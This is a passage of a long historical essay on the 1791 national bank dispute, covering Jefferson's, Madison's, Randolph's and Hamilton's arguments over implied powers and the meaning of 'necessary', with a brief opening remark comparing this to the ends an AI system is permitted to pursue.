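# Implied powers from the 1791 national bank dispute to McCulloch v. Maryland, and what they suggest for AI mandates

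## The bank bill of 1791 and the clause it tested

An implied power is an unlisted power that a government holds because it serves as a means to a listed one. The United States Constitution lists the powers of Congress, called enumerated powers, which include taxing, borrowing money, regulating interstate and foreign commerce, and establishing post offices. Chartering a bank is not on the list, but in the winter of 1790–91 Congress passed a bill to charter a national bank, and President George Washington asked his advisers whether it had the power to do so. Their written answers set out most of the positions that American lawyers have since held on implied powers. In 1819 the Supreme Court took up the same question, over a second national bank, in *McCulloch v. Maryland*. The problem arises whenever someone grants another party a list of ends without stating the means, including when a developer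 gives an AI system a list of permitted ends.

### The list and the clause at its end

No list of powers like this one could have worked without some implied powers. In *Necessary and Proper Clause*, the law professors Lawson and Siegel disagree about how far implied powers may go, but they start from the same plain examples. The framers assumed that there would be federal departments and officers, yet never expressly empowered Congress to create them. They let Congress punish counterfeiting and piracy but listed no general power to punish violations of federal law.

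Congress does both of these things under the last item in Article I, Section 8, now called the Necessary and Proper Clause. It lets Congress "make all Laws which shall be necessary and proper for carrying into Execution" the powers listed above it and "all other Powers vested by this Constitution in the Government of the United States ..." The clause adds no new end, so a law passed under it has to carry some other power into execution. The 1791 dispute was about how closely the law had to be connected to that power, and most of it concerned the meaning of "necessary."

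The Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, limited Congress more strictly than the Constitution that replaced them. Under the Articles, each state kept "every power, jurisdiction, and right" not "expressly delegated" to Congress. *The Essential Characteristic* (Primus, 2018), a history of the bank debate, reports finding no one in the founding generation who thought this left Congress any powers beyond its express ones.

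The Tenth Amendment looks like the same provision carried over without the word "expressly." Under it, "powers not delegated to the United States by the Constitution" and not forbidden to the states "are reserved to the States respectively, or to the people." Constituting America's *Amendment X* points out that the missing word is the one that matters most.

Congress deliberately left the word "expressly" out of the Tenth Amendment. When the House debated the amendment in August 1789, Thomas Tudor Tucker of South Carolina moved to add the word. James Madison, then a congressman from Virginia, objected that nobody could confine a government to express powers. The University of Chicago Press' *Amendment X* records him telling the House that "there must necessarily be admitted powers by implication," unless a constitution went into every minute detail. Roger Sherman of Connecticut agreed, observing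 that corporations hold the powers that go with being a corporation whether or not anyone has written them down, according to Teaching American History's *Debate on Amendments to the Constitution*. The House rejected the word by 32 votes to 17, according to DocsTeach's *House Journal First Session First Congress*.

James Jackson of Georgia and Michael Jenifer Stone of Maryland voted to add "expressly," and Fisher Ames of Massachusetts voted against it. Eighteen months later, Jackson and Stone opposed the bank, and Ames was its leading defender on the floor. Madison fits this pattern less neatly, because he led the fight against the bank but still accepted implied powers.

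The absence of "expressly" shows that Congress expected some implied powers to exist, but not how many. The amendment was not yet law when the bank bill came up, since the states were still ratifying it. Thomas Jefferson, the Secretary of State, cited it as the "XIIth," its place among the twelve amendments that Congress had sent out. Both sides still argued from it, and the old word kept reappearing. Even Ames includes "expressly" when he paraphrases the amendment in the published report of the House debate, *On the Establishment of a National Bank*.

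### Principal and agent

Eighteenth-century Americans already knew this problem from private business, where a principal grants authority and an agent acts under it. Lawson offers the case of a landowner who appoints a manager for a farm. The document of appointment names the main task but can't cover every decision, and eventually the manager needs to know whether he may lease the farm or sell it. An agent who sells goods overseas similarly needs to know whether he may give credit when a customer asks for it. Owners dealt with this by adding a general clause about incidental powers, and custom filled in what the clause left vague. By the late eighteenth century, Lawson writes, authority to manage a farm normally included authority to lease it, but an owner who also wanted the manager to have authority to sell it had to put that in writing.

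The Constitution is a close parallel, with the people as the owner and Congress as the manager. Madison reasoned in much this way in the House. He argued that the people had ceded certain of the powers they held, and that anyone who wanted to use a power should be able to point to the grant.

Lawson goes further and holds that the Necessary and Proper Clause is an incidental-powers clause of the kind found in private agency documents. The committee that drafted it consisted of four practicing lawyers, who knew how to write such documents, and a businessman, who knew how to use them. Siegel instead traces the clause to a resolution of the Constitutional Convention that Congress should be able to legislate for the general interests of the Union, and wherever the states could not manage separately. If Siegel is right, an agent's customary powers are a poor measure of what Congress may do. The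 comparison with agency law helps explain the argument of 1791 whichever of them is right about the drafting, but it does not settle whether the bank was constitutional, which Lawson himself calls a close question.

### What a charter did

A corporation is a body the law treats as a single person, separate from its members and able to outlast them. In 1791 investors who wanted to form one generally had to ask a legislature for a charter, an act creating that one corporation by name. Congress's charter incorporated everyone who bought shares in the bank as "The President, Directors and Company, of the Bank of the United States." Under that name they could own land and goods worth up to $15 million, sue and be sued, use a common seal and make their own by-laws.

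Merchants could lend money together without a charter, but they could not change the rules of property by private agreement, and those rules belonged to the states. Jefferson began his *Opinion on the Constitutionality of the Bill for Establishing a National Bank* with a list of the rules that the bill would override. It would let a corporation receive land in spite of the laws of mortmain, which kept land out of corporate hands. Foreign shareholders could hold land through the bank, contrary to the laws of alienage. The property would pass to successors in the company instead of to heirs, and would be exempt from escheat, the rule by which land goes to the state when an owner dies without heirs. The bill would also give the bank a monopoly of banking under national authority and, as Jefferson expected judges to read it, a power to make rules that the state legislatures could not override.

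Jefferson opposed the bank, and his list makes it sound as if the bank could become a great landowner. The Act let it keep only the land it needed for its own premises and land it acquired through mortgages and unpaid debts. But Jefferson was right that creating a corporation meant making an exception to a good deal of state law, which is why the bill's opponents did not regard incorporation as a mere detail of running the Treasury.

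### The bank that Hamilton proposed

Alexander Hamilton, the Secretary of the Treasury, had designed the bank. The House heard his plan on 13 December 1790, according to the title page of *Report of the Secretary of the Treasury*, though Primus says he delivered it a day later. The country then had three banks, in Philadelphia, New York and Boston, and Hamilton argued in *Report on a National Bank* that none of them could serve as a national bank. Only the Philadelphia bank had dealt directly with the federal government, and its new Pennsylvania charter restricted it too much for that role.

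Hamilton argued that a bank would help both the economy and the government. Coin in a merchant's chest earns nothing while the merchant waits for an opportunity, but the same coin in a bank can support loans of a much larger amount. A bank could also lend to the Treasury quickly in an emergency and make the government's payments easier. The government paid interest on its debt at thirteen different places, so it had to accumulate coin before each payment day or send it to those places at some expense and risk. Banknotes that people everywhere accepted as equal to coin would remove most of that trouble. The National Park Service's *Congress Establishes the First Bank of the United States* also describes the bank's routine work, which was to collect tax revenue, keep the government's funds safe, move money around the country and pay the government's bills.

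The bank's capital was to be $10 million, in 25,000 shares of $400. Private subscribers would pay a quarter of the price in gold and silver and three quarters in federal debt that bore six percent interest. Hamilton explained that he included debt because nobody could collect enough coin in one place in America. The government could take up to $2 million of the stock. It would pay for its shares with money raised by other loans, borrow an equal sum back from the bank, and repay that in ten yearly installments. Jefferson thought this circular arrangement absurd. Hamilton had already argued in his report that it would put more coin in the vaults early on.

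The government would own a fifth of the stock but would not run the bank. Hamilton wanted it under private direction because he expected that any government that needed money badly enough would abuse a bank it controlled. Twenty-five directors, all shareholders and citizens, would manage the bank, and the Treasury would have the right to see its general accounts up to once a week.

The charter gave the bank considerable privileges. The government had to accept the bank's notes for taxes and all other payments to the United States, as long as the notes were payable on demand in coin. Congress pledged to establish no other bank while the charter lasted, and the directors could open branches anywhere in the country. In return, the bank could not trade in ordinary goods, buy public debt or charge more than six percent on its loans. It also needed an act of Congress to lend the federal government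 more than $100,000. Hamilton had wanted the charter to run until the government paid off the debt in the bank's capital, but Congress set it to expire on 4 March 1811, a little over twenty years later.

In the preamble, Congress described the bank as "very conducive to the successful conducting of the national finances," likely to make loans easier to get, and good for trade and industry. It did not call the bank necessary there or name any enumerated power that the bank was meant to carry out.

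### From the Senate to Washington's desk

The bill went to the Senate in late December 1790. The senators met behind closed doors, argued in January over share subscriptions and whether the charter should end in 1801 or 1811, and passed the bill by voice vote on 20 January 1791. One fifth of those present could have forced a roll call, but they did not. According to Primus, no one raised a constitutional objection of any weight at this stage. His strongest evidence is the diary of William Maclay, a Pennsylvania senator who thought banks hostile to republican government and called Hamilton a "damnable Villain." On 24 December Maclay briefly wondered in his diary whether someone might question the power to incorporate, but dismissed the idea. He never mentioned it in his notes on the January debates.

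Primus concludes that Madison devised the constitutional argument late, to support objections he held on other grounds. The evidence is mostly the silence of people who had every reason to speak up. Madison, however, told the House that he had long held the opinion.

The House took up the bill on 1 February. Jackson attacked it as a favor to merchants at the expense of farmers. On 2 February Madison discussed the merits and dangers of banks at length, then denied that Congress had the power to create one. Ames answered the next day, and on 8 February the bill passed 39 to 20. Northern members cast 33 of the votes in favor, and southern members cast nearly all the votes against.

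The dispute was partly about geography. Congress had agreed to move the capital from Philadelphia to the Potomac in 1800, and a large bank in Philadelphia might make the government reluctant to leave. Ames wrote privately that this was the real fear, and that many of Madison's own supporters laughed at the constitutional objection. Ames was the bill's chief advocate, so his account deserves some skepticism. Even if he was right about the motives, they don't affect whether the constitutional argument was sound.

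Washington had ten days to sign the bill or send it back. He first asked Edmund Randolph, the Attorney General, who concluded in his opinion of 12 February that the Constitution did not warrant the bill. Jefferson agreed in his opinion of 15 February. Washington sent both papers to Hamilton on 16 February and asked him by letter for a written reply on the "validity and propriety" of the Act. He also discussed the bill several times with Madison and asked him to prepare a veto message in case it was needed. Madison's draft of 21 February survives as *To George Washington from James Madison*. In a memorandum written decades later, Madison recalled that the President had been "greatly perplexed" and that he himself had come away from their talks expecting a veto.

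Hamilton delivered his *Opinion on the Constitutionality of an Act to Establish a Bank* on 23 February. Washington signed two days later, so close to the deadline that one of the bill's advocates had been working out whether it had already become law without his signature. The National Park Service credits Hamilton's paper with persuading Washington to sign. The bank opened in Philadelphia on 12 December 1791, according to Federal Reserve History's *The First Bank of the United States*.

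Ames had begun his speech by asking whether the House was confined to the powers granted by the letter of the Constitution or could safely rely on implication. A few members took extreme positions. William Giles of Virginia denied that Congress had any incidental powers, and Primus finds others who thought it could do whatever the Constitution did not prohibit. Madison and Washington's three advisers took positions in between. They agreed that the list limited Congress and that some unlisted means came with it, but they disagreed about which means, a question that any list of granted ends leaves open. Jefferson accepted only means without which a listed power would be useless. Madison and Randolph wanted a close connection between the means and a listed power, while Hamilton required only an obvious relation to a listed end, provided the Constitution did not forbid the means.

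## Jefferson's test of strict necessity

Of Washington's advisers, Jefferson would have allowed Congress the fewest means beyond those listed in the Constitution. He started from the Tenth Amendment, warning that a single step past its limits would open "a boundless field of power." He then concluded that the bank was not authorized by the listed powers or by either of the two general phrases that its supporters might rely on.

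### The listed powers and the general welfare

Jefferson ruled out the taxing power because the bill laid no tax and paid no debt. If it had raised money, he added, it would have been void because it began in the Senate, and revenue bills must begin in the House. He also ruled out the borrowing power, since the bill borrowed nothing and the bank's shareholders would be as free as anyone else to refuse the government a loan. Nor did he think that chartering a bank regulated commerce. It created notes that people could buy and sell, but a farmer who grows a bushel of wheat also creates something to trade and does not regulate commerce by doing so. If the charter did count as regulating commerce, he argued, it would reach trade inside each state, which the Constitution left to the state legislatures.

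Hamilton's reply, the *Final Version of an Opinion on the Constitutionality of an Act* (Founders Online), corrected parts of Jefferson's argument. Jefferson had said that the government's loan from the bank would only repay the money it was putting in. Hamilton answered that the loan was real, because the government would still own its shares and would gain or lose the difference between the dividends and the interest. He also noted that every regulation of foreign trade affects trade inside the states. Both points are sound, but neither brings the bank under a listed power, because chartering a lender is not borrowing. Hamilton mainly argued that the bank was a means of carrying out the listed powers, so the general phrases mattered more.

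The first of these concerned the general welfare. The Constitution lets Congress lay taxes to pay the debts and provide for the general welfare, and a supporter of the bank could read that as permission to do anything that would benefit the country. Jefferson read it as a statement of what taxes are for. On the broader reading, the other listed powers would be pointless, because a Congress that could already do anything useful would not need a separate power to borrow money. Congress would also be the only judge of what was useful, so it could do whatever harm it liked.

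Jefferson held to this for the rest of his life. In *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Albert Gallatin*, written in 1817 after the President vetoed a bill for internal improvements, he called it almost the only landmark that still divided Federalists from Republicans. He had become stricter by then. In another passage of the letter, reprinted in *Article 1, Section 8, Clause 1* of The Founders' Constitution, he treats the list as a limit even on the purposes for which Congress may raise money. In 1791 Hamilton agreed that the phrase was about taxing, but thought Congress could spend the proceeds on any object that was general rather than local. That would cover buying shares in a bank but would not, by itself, cover creating one.

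### "Necessary" and the length of the list

Jefferson dealt with the second general phrase, the Necessary and Proper Clause, in two sentences. He argued that Congress could carry out all of its listed powers without a bank, so a bank was not necessary and the clause did not authorize it.

Supporters had argued that a bank would make taxes easier to collect. Jefferson answered that the Constitution allows only necessary means, not merely convenient ones. He defined necessary means as those "without which the grant of the power would be nugatory," or worthless.

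Jefferson's main reason for the strict definition was the length of the list of powers. There was no power, he wrote, that "ingenuity may not torture into a convenience" to some item on it. An unlisted power has to help with only one item, so each item the framers added would give Congress another way to justify one. Under a test of convenience, a long list would therefore confine Congress less than a short one. Jefferson thought this test would make the list useless, as would the broad reading of the general welfare phrase.

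Jefferson's argument is a good one against making convenience the whole test, but it is weaker support for strict necessity. A means can be more than convenient without being indispensable, and Jefferson did not explain why the Constitution allows nothing in between. Hamilton conceded that departing from the literal meaning of a grant risks error and abuse, but every implied power carries that risk, and Jefferson accepted some of them too.

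### Managing without a bank

Jefferson also argued that the bank would hardly even be convenient. The only general convenience to the government he found in Hamilton's report was that money would not have to travel back and forth between the states and the Treasury. He thought existing methods already prevented most of this movement.

Suppose the federal tax collector in Virginia holds a large sum in coin, and the Treasury owes interest and salaries to people there. The Treasury can send them treasury orders, which instruct the collector in writing to pay, and most of the coin never leaves the state. If the government needs any of the surplus in Philadelphia, the capital, the collector can buy a bill of exchange from a Virginia merchant who is owed money there. The merchant takes the coin in Virginia, and the Treasury collects the debt in Philadelphia. This works only while Philadelphia owes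 Virginia more than Virginia owes Philadelphia. Otherwise, Jefferson wrote, the coin has to travel, and all the banks in the world could not prevent it.

The Treasury could also use the existing banks. Jefferson believed that the Philadelphia bank was already doing this business. An account of the government's banking in FRASER, the online archive of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, confirms that federal officers kept using the Bank of North America from 1789 to 1791. Jefferson expected such banks to compete for the work. He feared that a national bank could insist on its own terms and that the public would not be free to use another.

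He was wrong about that. According to the same account, no law before 1809 required the Treasury to keep its money in any particular bank. Jefferson relied on this freedom himself in 1802, when he was President. He recommended dividing the government's deposits among all the banks to keep them "competitors for our favors," in a letter to his Treasury Secretary, Albert Gallatin, printed in *The Writings of Albert Gallatin, vol. 1*.

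Hamilton found a gap in the scheme of treasury orders. Some states had many public creditors but collected little tax. If such a state's trade with the capital was roughly even, the Treasury would have to send coin there unless people there accepted banknotes instead. Jefferson had also ignored the coin that sat idle before each interest payment. Hamilton, who had to make those payments, probably had the better practical argument. That argument does not help him under Jefferson's test, because the Treasury could still have sent the coin. Jefferson remarked that a bank whose notes passed all over the world would be more convenient still, but that it did not follow that anyone had the power to establish one.

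This example raises a problem for his definition, though. The Treasury could pay by order, by bill of exchange, through the Philadelphia bank or by sending coin, so none of these methods is necessary if "necessary" means indispensable. Jefferson can't have meant that, since he recommended three of them. He was probably applying the test to powers rather than methods. Anyone who collects and owes money can write orders and buy bills, but chartering a bank takes a further power, and he wrote that the Treasury's business had been "well done without this assumption." On this reading, Congress may claim an unlisted power only when the powers it already has are not enough.

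### Overriding state law

The bank would also override the state rules on land and inheritance that Jefferson had cited at the start of his opinion. He believed the Constitution let Congress do this only for "a necessity invincible by any other means," not for "a shade or two of convenience." His test was already so strict that this requirement could add little to it. But here he was weighing the need for a measure against what it would displace, which is easier to defend than his definition of "necessary." An unlisted power to change who may hold land in Virginia takes authority from the state, unlike an unlisted power to arrange the Treasury's own payments.

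Hamilton replied that the states kept changing these laws themselves, especially the law of inheritance, so they could hardly be foundations. He also denied that the bank would be a monopoly, since the states could charter as many other banks as they wanted and individuals could still go into banking. He argued that if Congress could never alter state law, all its powers would be useless. Its powers over bankruptcy and foreign coin, for example, necessarily change the laws of some states.

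The last argument does not answer Jefferson's question, because the Constitution lists the powers over bankruptcy and foreign coin. Jefferson was asking how much need would justify using an unlisted power to override state law. Hamilton accepted a milder form of the same principle when he wrote that a slighter relation to a listed end could be enough if the measure abridged no existing right of a state or an individual.

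### The motion that the convention rejected

Jefferson's one piece of historical evidence was his claim that the convention that wrote the Constitution had rejected a proposal to let Congress open canals and an amendment to let it create corporations. One reason given in the debate, he said, was that the power to create corporations would let Congress set up a bank, which would turn the great cities against the Constitution.

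Jefferson was in Paris during the convention, so he was relying on someone else's account, probably Madison's. According to *Speech in Congress Opposing the National Bank*, Madison had told the House on 2 February that he "well recollected" that the convention had rejected a power to grant charters. He did not mention in that remark that he had proposed the power himself.

According to Madison's notes, in Teaching American History's *Friday, September 14*, Benjamin Franklin moved to let Congress provide for cutting canals. Madison suggested widening this into a power to grant charters where the national interest required them and individual states could not act, and Randolph seconded him. Rufus King of Massachusetts thought the power unnecessary and warned that people in Philadelphia and New York would connect it with a bank. James Wilson of Pennsylvania doubted that it would cause such trouble.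 The delegates then voted on canals alone and rejected the motion, eight states to three. The wider proposal failed with it, without a separate vote.

Hamilton did not have these notes, which stayed unpublished until 1840. He replied that no authentic document settled what the proposal had covered, and that people remembered it differently. Some said the delegates had thought the power improper, while others said the delegates had thought it unnecessary to spell out. In any case, he argued, lawyers should look for the framers' intention in the text.

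Jefferson's account was roughly accurate, but the notes support Hamilton's caution about what to infer from it. On the same day, the convention voted down a power to establish a university after Gouverneur Morris said that Congress's authority over the capital would already cover it. It also voted down a declaration protecting the press after Roger Sherman said that Congress had no power over the press. So delegates could vote against a clause because they thought Congress already had the power, or because they thought it had none. Madison's motion is some evidence that he and Randolph doubted in 1787 that Congress could otherwise grant charters, but it is little evidence of what the other delegates thought.

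### Hamilton's objections to the test

Hamilton thought that few measures of any government could pass Jefferson's test. He wrote that how necessary a measure is will always be a matter of opinion, so the degree of necessity can help Congress decide whether to act but can't settle whether it has the right to. Randolph, who also opposed the bank, gave Hamilton some support by defining "necessary" much more loosely than Jefferson did. The notes in Founders Online quote his definition of necessary means as "the natural means of executing a power." Hamilton also disputed Jefferson's account of what "necessary" ordinarily meant. His claim that Jefferson's reasoning would also stop the states from chartering banks is less persuasive, because state legislatures were not limited to a list of powers.

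Hamilton's best example was the act Congress had passed in August 1789 for the support of lighthouses, beacons, buoys and public piers. He traced it to the power to regulate trade, which would still have had value without the act. The states also had lighthouses already. *Samuel Adams to Elbridge Gerry*, also from August 1789, discusses one that Massachusetts had built on its own land and at its own expense. Jefferson's argument from the state banks would therefore count against the lighthouse act as well.

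Adams's letter also suggests a reply Jefferson could make. The Constitution gives Congress exclusive authority over places it buys with the state legislature's consent for forts and other "needful Buildings," and Adams thought these might include lighthouses. But the clause would not obviously cover buoys, and Adams used it to deny that Congress could control the lighthouse in question. In *Public Lands*, an 1807 Senate speech, Bayard said that the Constitution neither expressly gave nor recognized a power to erect lighthouses and piers. Jefferson did not apply the strict test himself when Wilmington asked for piers in 1802. He wrote to Gallatin that it was proper to hear all such claims and "adopt what is best," and raised no constitutional doubt. The lighthouse objection therefore succeeds unless Jefferson was willing to accept that Congress had no power to provide lighthouses.

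Hamilton next objected that a constitutional right must be the same today as tomorrow, so it can't depend on state banks that happen to exist now and may disappear. Later events gave this objection some support. In 1811, with the first bank's charter about to expire, Gallatin wrote to a congressional committee that he thought the assistance of banks was necessary for collecting the revenue punctually (letter in FRASER). Congress let the charter lapse, and the state banks later stopped redeeming their notes in coin. Gallatin recalled that they had been unwilling or unable to resume doing so until the second national bank opened (text in the Internet Archive). By Jefferson's test, then, a national bank might have been unconstitutional in 1791 and constitutional in 1816.

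Letting a federal power depend on circumstances is less absurd than Hamilton made it sound. Congress may call out the militia to suppress an insurrection only when there is one. The bank case is harder to accept because the states would control the relevant facts. Congress's powers would grow when state banks failed and shrink when they recovered, perhaps halfway through a national bank's charter.

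Hamilton also objected that Jefferson had made extreme necessity the ordinary standard. He argued that people plead extreme necessity to excuse exceeding their authority, so it is a poor rule for the everyday use of that authority. Logically, he overstated this, since some indispensable means are routine, such as appointing people to collect a tax. But in practice, officials under very tight limits may well overstep them, and Jefferson more than once put practical need above a legal limit. According to the editorial note to his opinion, he had argued in 1785 for a treaty that he considered beyond the powers of the Confederation. In 1802 he let a frigate sail for the Mediterranean after Gallatin had told him that the money appropriated for the purpose had run out. He asked whether they could record the excess as a debt for Congress to cover later. Neither case concerned implied powers under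 the Constitution.

### When the arguments balance

Jefferson ended his opinion with advice on when to use the veto. The veto existed to protect the President, the courts and the states against Congress, and he thought the states needed that protection here. But he said the President should veto the bill only if he was "tolerably clear" that the Constitution did not authorize it. If the arguments for and against it were evenly balanced, respect for the legislature should decide the matter in the bill's favor.

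Washington could therefore follow Jefferson's advice and still sign the bill if he found the question close. The editorial note suggests that Hamilton's paper may not have removed all of Washington's doubts.

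## Madison's and Randolph's demand for a close connection

Madison and Randolph agreed with Jefferson that Congress could not charter the bank, but they were slightly less strict about means the Constitution does not list. Both required a close connection between the means and a listed power. Madison's test also required that the means not itself be a power of great importance.

Madison set out this test in the House on 2 February 1791, nearly two weeks before Jefferson wrote his opinion. His argument began with the claim, in his *Speech in Congress Opposing the National Bank*, that Congress had only particular powers and that the rest stayed "in other hands." Under a general grant, Congress could have done anything that the grant did not withhold.

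Some of the bank's supporters thought Congress could act for the general welfare as long as it left the states free to act too. Madison answered that this reasoning would let Congress pay religious teachers in every parish, provided it did not disturb the other teachers. He thought interference with the states did not determine whether Congress had a power. Congress could not use a power it lacked, even where no state objected, but it could use a power it had even against a state's constitution. Jefferson, by contrast, would soon cite the state laws that the bank overrode as a reason to oppose it.

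### Madison's rules of interpretation

Before he turned to any clause, Madison gave the House five rules for reading the Constitution:

1. A reading that destroys the defining character of the government cannot be right.
2. Where the meaning is clear, readers must accept the consequences. Where it is doubtful, they may judge a reading by its consequences.
3. In a dispute, the intention of the parties to the Constitution is a proper guide, if there is reasonable evidence of it.
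4. What people said about the Constitution at the time is reasonable evidence of that intention.
5. Whether the Constitution implies a power depends on how important the power is, as well as on how incidental it is to a listed one.

The rule about importance assumes that the more important a power is, the less likely the framers were to leave it to inference. Farm owners made a similar assumption when they put a manager's authority to sell the farm in writing.

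Madison thought the Necessary and Proper Clause covered only "direct and incidental means," the lesser powers that normally come with a greater one. He thought Congress would have had these powers even without the clause.

Madison also argued from how the framers had written the list of powers. They gave Congress power over the value of money but added a power to punish counterfeiting, and they gave it the power to declare war but added powers to raise armies and make rules for them. An army is much more closely connected to war than a bank is to borrowing, so if the framers listed the power to raise armies, they probably did not leave the power to create a bank to inference. Madison admitted that not every insertion or omission was deliberate. Congress also punishes many other federal crimes without any listed power to do so, which the reasoning from counterfeiting would forbid. According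 to *On the Establishment of a National Bank*, Ames replied that Congress could have raised armies even if the list had not mentioned them. Madison was stricter about such gaps, saying that if the framers had forgotten the power to make treaties, the country could only have regretted the omission or amended the Constitution.

How strictly Madison read the word "necessary" in 1791 is less clear. He told the House that the bank was at most convenient, since the government could collect taxes a little in advance, borrow from individuals or use the existing banks. That sounds like Jefferson's reading, but Calabresi, Kostial and Lawson (2023), in *What McCulloch v. Maryland Got Wrong*, place Madison between Jefferson and Hamilton and say that he rejected Jefferson's position during the House debate. They cite a passage calling for a "more liberal construction" of the clause, which the published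 report of the debate prints under Madison's name. The passage is almost certainly the rest of a speech by Theodore Sedgwick of Massachusetts, who supported the bill, because it directly follows his remarks and goes on to defend the bank. Madison's own speech supports the middle position less directly, through its emphasis on incidental means. He stated that position much more clearly in 1819.

### Why a charter was important

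Madison gave several reasons for treating the power to grant the charter as an important one. The charter would create an artificial person with civil rights that nobody could otherwise claim. He compared this to naturalizing a foreigner, and asked whether Congress could have done that without an express power. The charter would also let the bank own land, although he read the Constitution as barring Congress itself from buying land in a state without the state legislature's consent. It would create a monopoly and lead to new criminal penalties, perhaps including death.

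Madison was also troubled by the bank's power to make by-laws. The bill required that they not be contrary to law, and he asked which law this meant. If it meant federal law, there was still so little of it that the bank could do almost as it liked, and its by-laws would override state laws. If it meant state law, any state could destroy a federal institution.

Madison concluded that the power to incorporate was "a distinct, an independent and substantive prerogative," and that the framers would have listed it if they had meant Congress to have it. Hamilton answered that a corporation was an instrument like any other.

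### The chain of implications

The power to borrow money was the most promising basis for the bank, but Madison pointed out that the bill did not borrow a shilling. Supporters said the power to borrow included a power to make willing people able to lend. Madison replied that Congress might as well claim a power to compel people who were able but unwilling. Ames said that compulsion would be an abuse of the power, and so not a fair argument against it. Ames was right that compulsion is different, since a loan the lender cannot refuse is closer to a tax. But Madison's main objection was to what else Congress could do if it had a power to create lenders.

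Madison took the House through the reasoning behind the bank bill one step at a time. Congress may borrow money, so it may help people accumulate capital that they could lend. Accumulating capital then becomes an end, and a bank is the means. The bank becomes an end in turn, and the means are a charter, a monopoly and severe punishments. If Congress could link such remote implications together, Madison said, the chain would "reach every object of legislation."

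Madison gave examples of how far this reasoning would reach. If the power to borrow let Congress increase people's ability to lend, Congress could charter manufacturing companies or grant monopolies in every branch of domestic industry, because anything that makes people richer makes them better able to lend. By the same reasoning, the taxing power would let Congress subsidize and regulate farming, manufacturing and commerce, because people can pay more tax when the country prospers.

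An example with invented numbers shows how such a chain can fail. Suppose that each means has a 0.8 chance of achieving the end it directly serves, and that the Constitution requires a chance of at least 0.7. The charter helps the bank operate, the bank helps capital accumulate, and accumulated capital helps the government borrow. Each link passes by itself. But the charter helps the government borrow only if all three links hold, and the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Even a chain of two links would fall short, at 0.64. For a chain of three to reach 0.7, each link would need a chance of about 0.89.

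This calculation assumes that the links succeed or fail independently and that there is only one route from the charter to the loan. With a second independent route of the same strength, the chance that at least one worked would be about 0.76, and the charter would pass. So the arithmetic does not show that the bank was unconstitutional. Anyone who applies a test of this kind should still measure a means against the listed power itself, because a series of acceptable steps can end in something that does little for that power.

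It also leaves out Madison's concern about how much of national life Congress could reach, which he had in addition to his concern about weak links. A monopoly over manufacturing might produce loans very reliably and score 0.9, but Congress would still be controlling manufacturing through its power to borrow.

### Whether the bank was three links away

Madison's count of three links is doubtful, because the bank itself was going to lend to the government. The bill provided for a first loan, equal to what the government paid for its shares. According to the preamble, reprinted in Mount Vernon's *Act to incorporate the subscribers to the Bank of the United States*, the bank would make it easier to obtain loans "for the use of the government, in sudden emergencies." In the report of his speech, Madison's paraphrase of the preamble stops at "the obtaining of loans." Without the rest, the preamble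 seems to refer only to easier credit in general, which would help the government much less directly.

On this view the bank is one step from the power to borrow. Accumulating capital is how a bank gets money to lend, and the charter is how Congress creates the bank. Someone who counts the charter separately gets two links. In the invented example, one link passes at 0.8 and two links fail at 0.64, so the answer would depend on how someone divides a single transaction. Almost any ordinary measure looks like a chain if one describes it in enough steps. Collecting taxes requires collectors, and collectors need salaries, but nobody in 1791 thought Congress couldn't pay them.

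Madison's examples from Britain are harder to answer. He said the East India Company had lent to the British government just as the Bank of England had, and that the South Sea Company was a larger creditor than either. Both companies lent directly, so if direct lending is enough, Congress could charter a large trading company under its power to borrow money, without relying on its power over trade.

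A supporter of the bank could reply that a trading company exists to trade and only lends on the side. That distinction is sensible, but it means that a direct connection is not enough and that an institution's other activities also matter. The bank had other business, such as lending to merchants, so the borrowing power justifies its loans to the government more easily than it justifies the whole institution.

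### Binding later Congresses

Madison also objected to the charter's twenty-year term, which would take the decision away from later Congresses. He said they had the same rights as the present one and that experience would make them "more capable of deciding on the subject." The charter would also bind voters for twenty years to an untried measure they had had no chance to consider. Madison said the Bank of England's charter had been for only eleven years, and the bank had paid for every renewal.

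This is weak evidence that the Constitution withheld the power, because Congress also binds its successors when it takes out a long loan, and borrowing is one of its listed powers. But it is a good reason for caution when Congress's power is in doubt, and Madison used it that way at the end of his speech. If the Constitution did give Congress the power, he argued, Congress did not need to use it immediately. If it did not, passing the bill would be usurpation and would set a dangerous precedent. And if the question was merely doubtful, Congress owed it to its successors and constituents to suspend an "irrevocable decision" until another session.

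Wrongly rejecting the bank would have been easier to correct than wrongly chartering it, because a later Congress could still charter a bank but could not easily take back a charter on which investors had relied. Madison's draft veto message, *To George Washington from James Madison, 21 February 1791*, made a smaller objection, that subscriptions would open too early for distant investors to take part. Congress corrected this in a supplementary act, but changing the terms after investors had put in their money would presumably have been much harder.

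Madison assumed that waiting would do little harm. Ames disagreed because he thought banks were indispensable in sudden emergencies, whose timing a government can't choose. But no emergency was in progress, and settling a doubt about twenty years of authority was worth a delay of one session. Later events also gave some support to Madison's claim that successors would know more. By 1816 the country had experience both with and without a national bank, and Madison, by then President, signed the second bank's charter.

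His advice differs from that of Jefferson, who told Washington to let the bill stand if the arguments were evenly balanced. But one can consistently accept both, because they were advising different people. A legislature that doubts its own authority can wait, while a President with the same doubt has to decide whether to overrule the legislature.

### Randolph's natural means

Randolph's looser definition of "necessary" comes in the last part of his opinion. The Bill of Rights Institute's *McCulloch v. Maryland (1819)* abridges the opinion, and Dellinger and Powell's *The Constitutionality of the Bank Bill* (1994) reprints it in full. Randolph first rejected the idea that the general qualities of the federal government, apart from its specified powers, allowed Congress to charter a bank. Then he turned to the Necessary and Proper Clause. "To be necessary is to be incidental," he wrote, meaning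 to be the natural means of executing a power.

This definition avoids the difficulty Jefferson's had with the Treasury's several ways of paying its creditors. None was indispensable, but Randolph's definition allows them all because they were natural ways for a government to pay.

Its weakness is that Randolph did not explain, at least in the abridged text, what makes a means natural. Governments had long borrowed from banks, as Madison's examples from Britain show, so someone could fairly call a bank a natural means of borrowing. Hamilton used almost the same language, asking whether a means had a "natural relation" to a lawful end, and decided in favor of the bank.

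Randolph tentatively read the word "proper" as a further limit on Congress. If "and proper" meant anything, he wrote, it restricted the powers of Congress, because a means then had to be proper as well as necessary, and "perhaps expedient also." He did not say what would make a means improper.

Randolph seems to have relied more on where a broad reading would lead. He posed an "eternal question" to anyone who built new powers on the clause, asking whether their reading would not end in unlimited power. Madison had made the same argument with his chain of implications. It is a fair challenge to a theory of implied powers, but it does not show that a particular means is too remote, because someone could accept the bank and still refuse to go any further.

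### The charge of inconsistency

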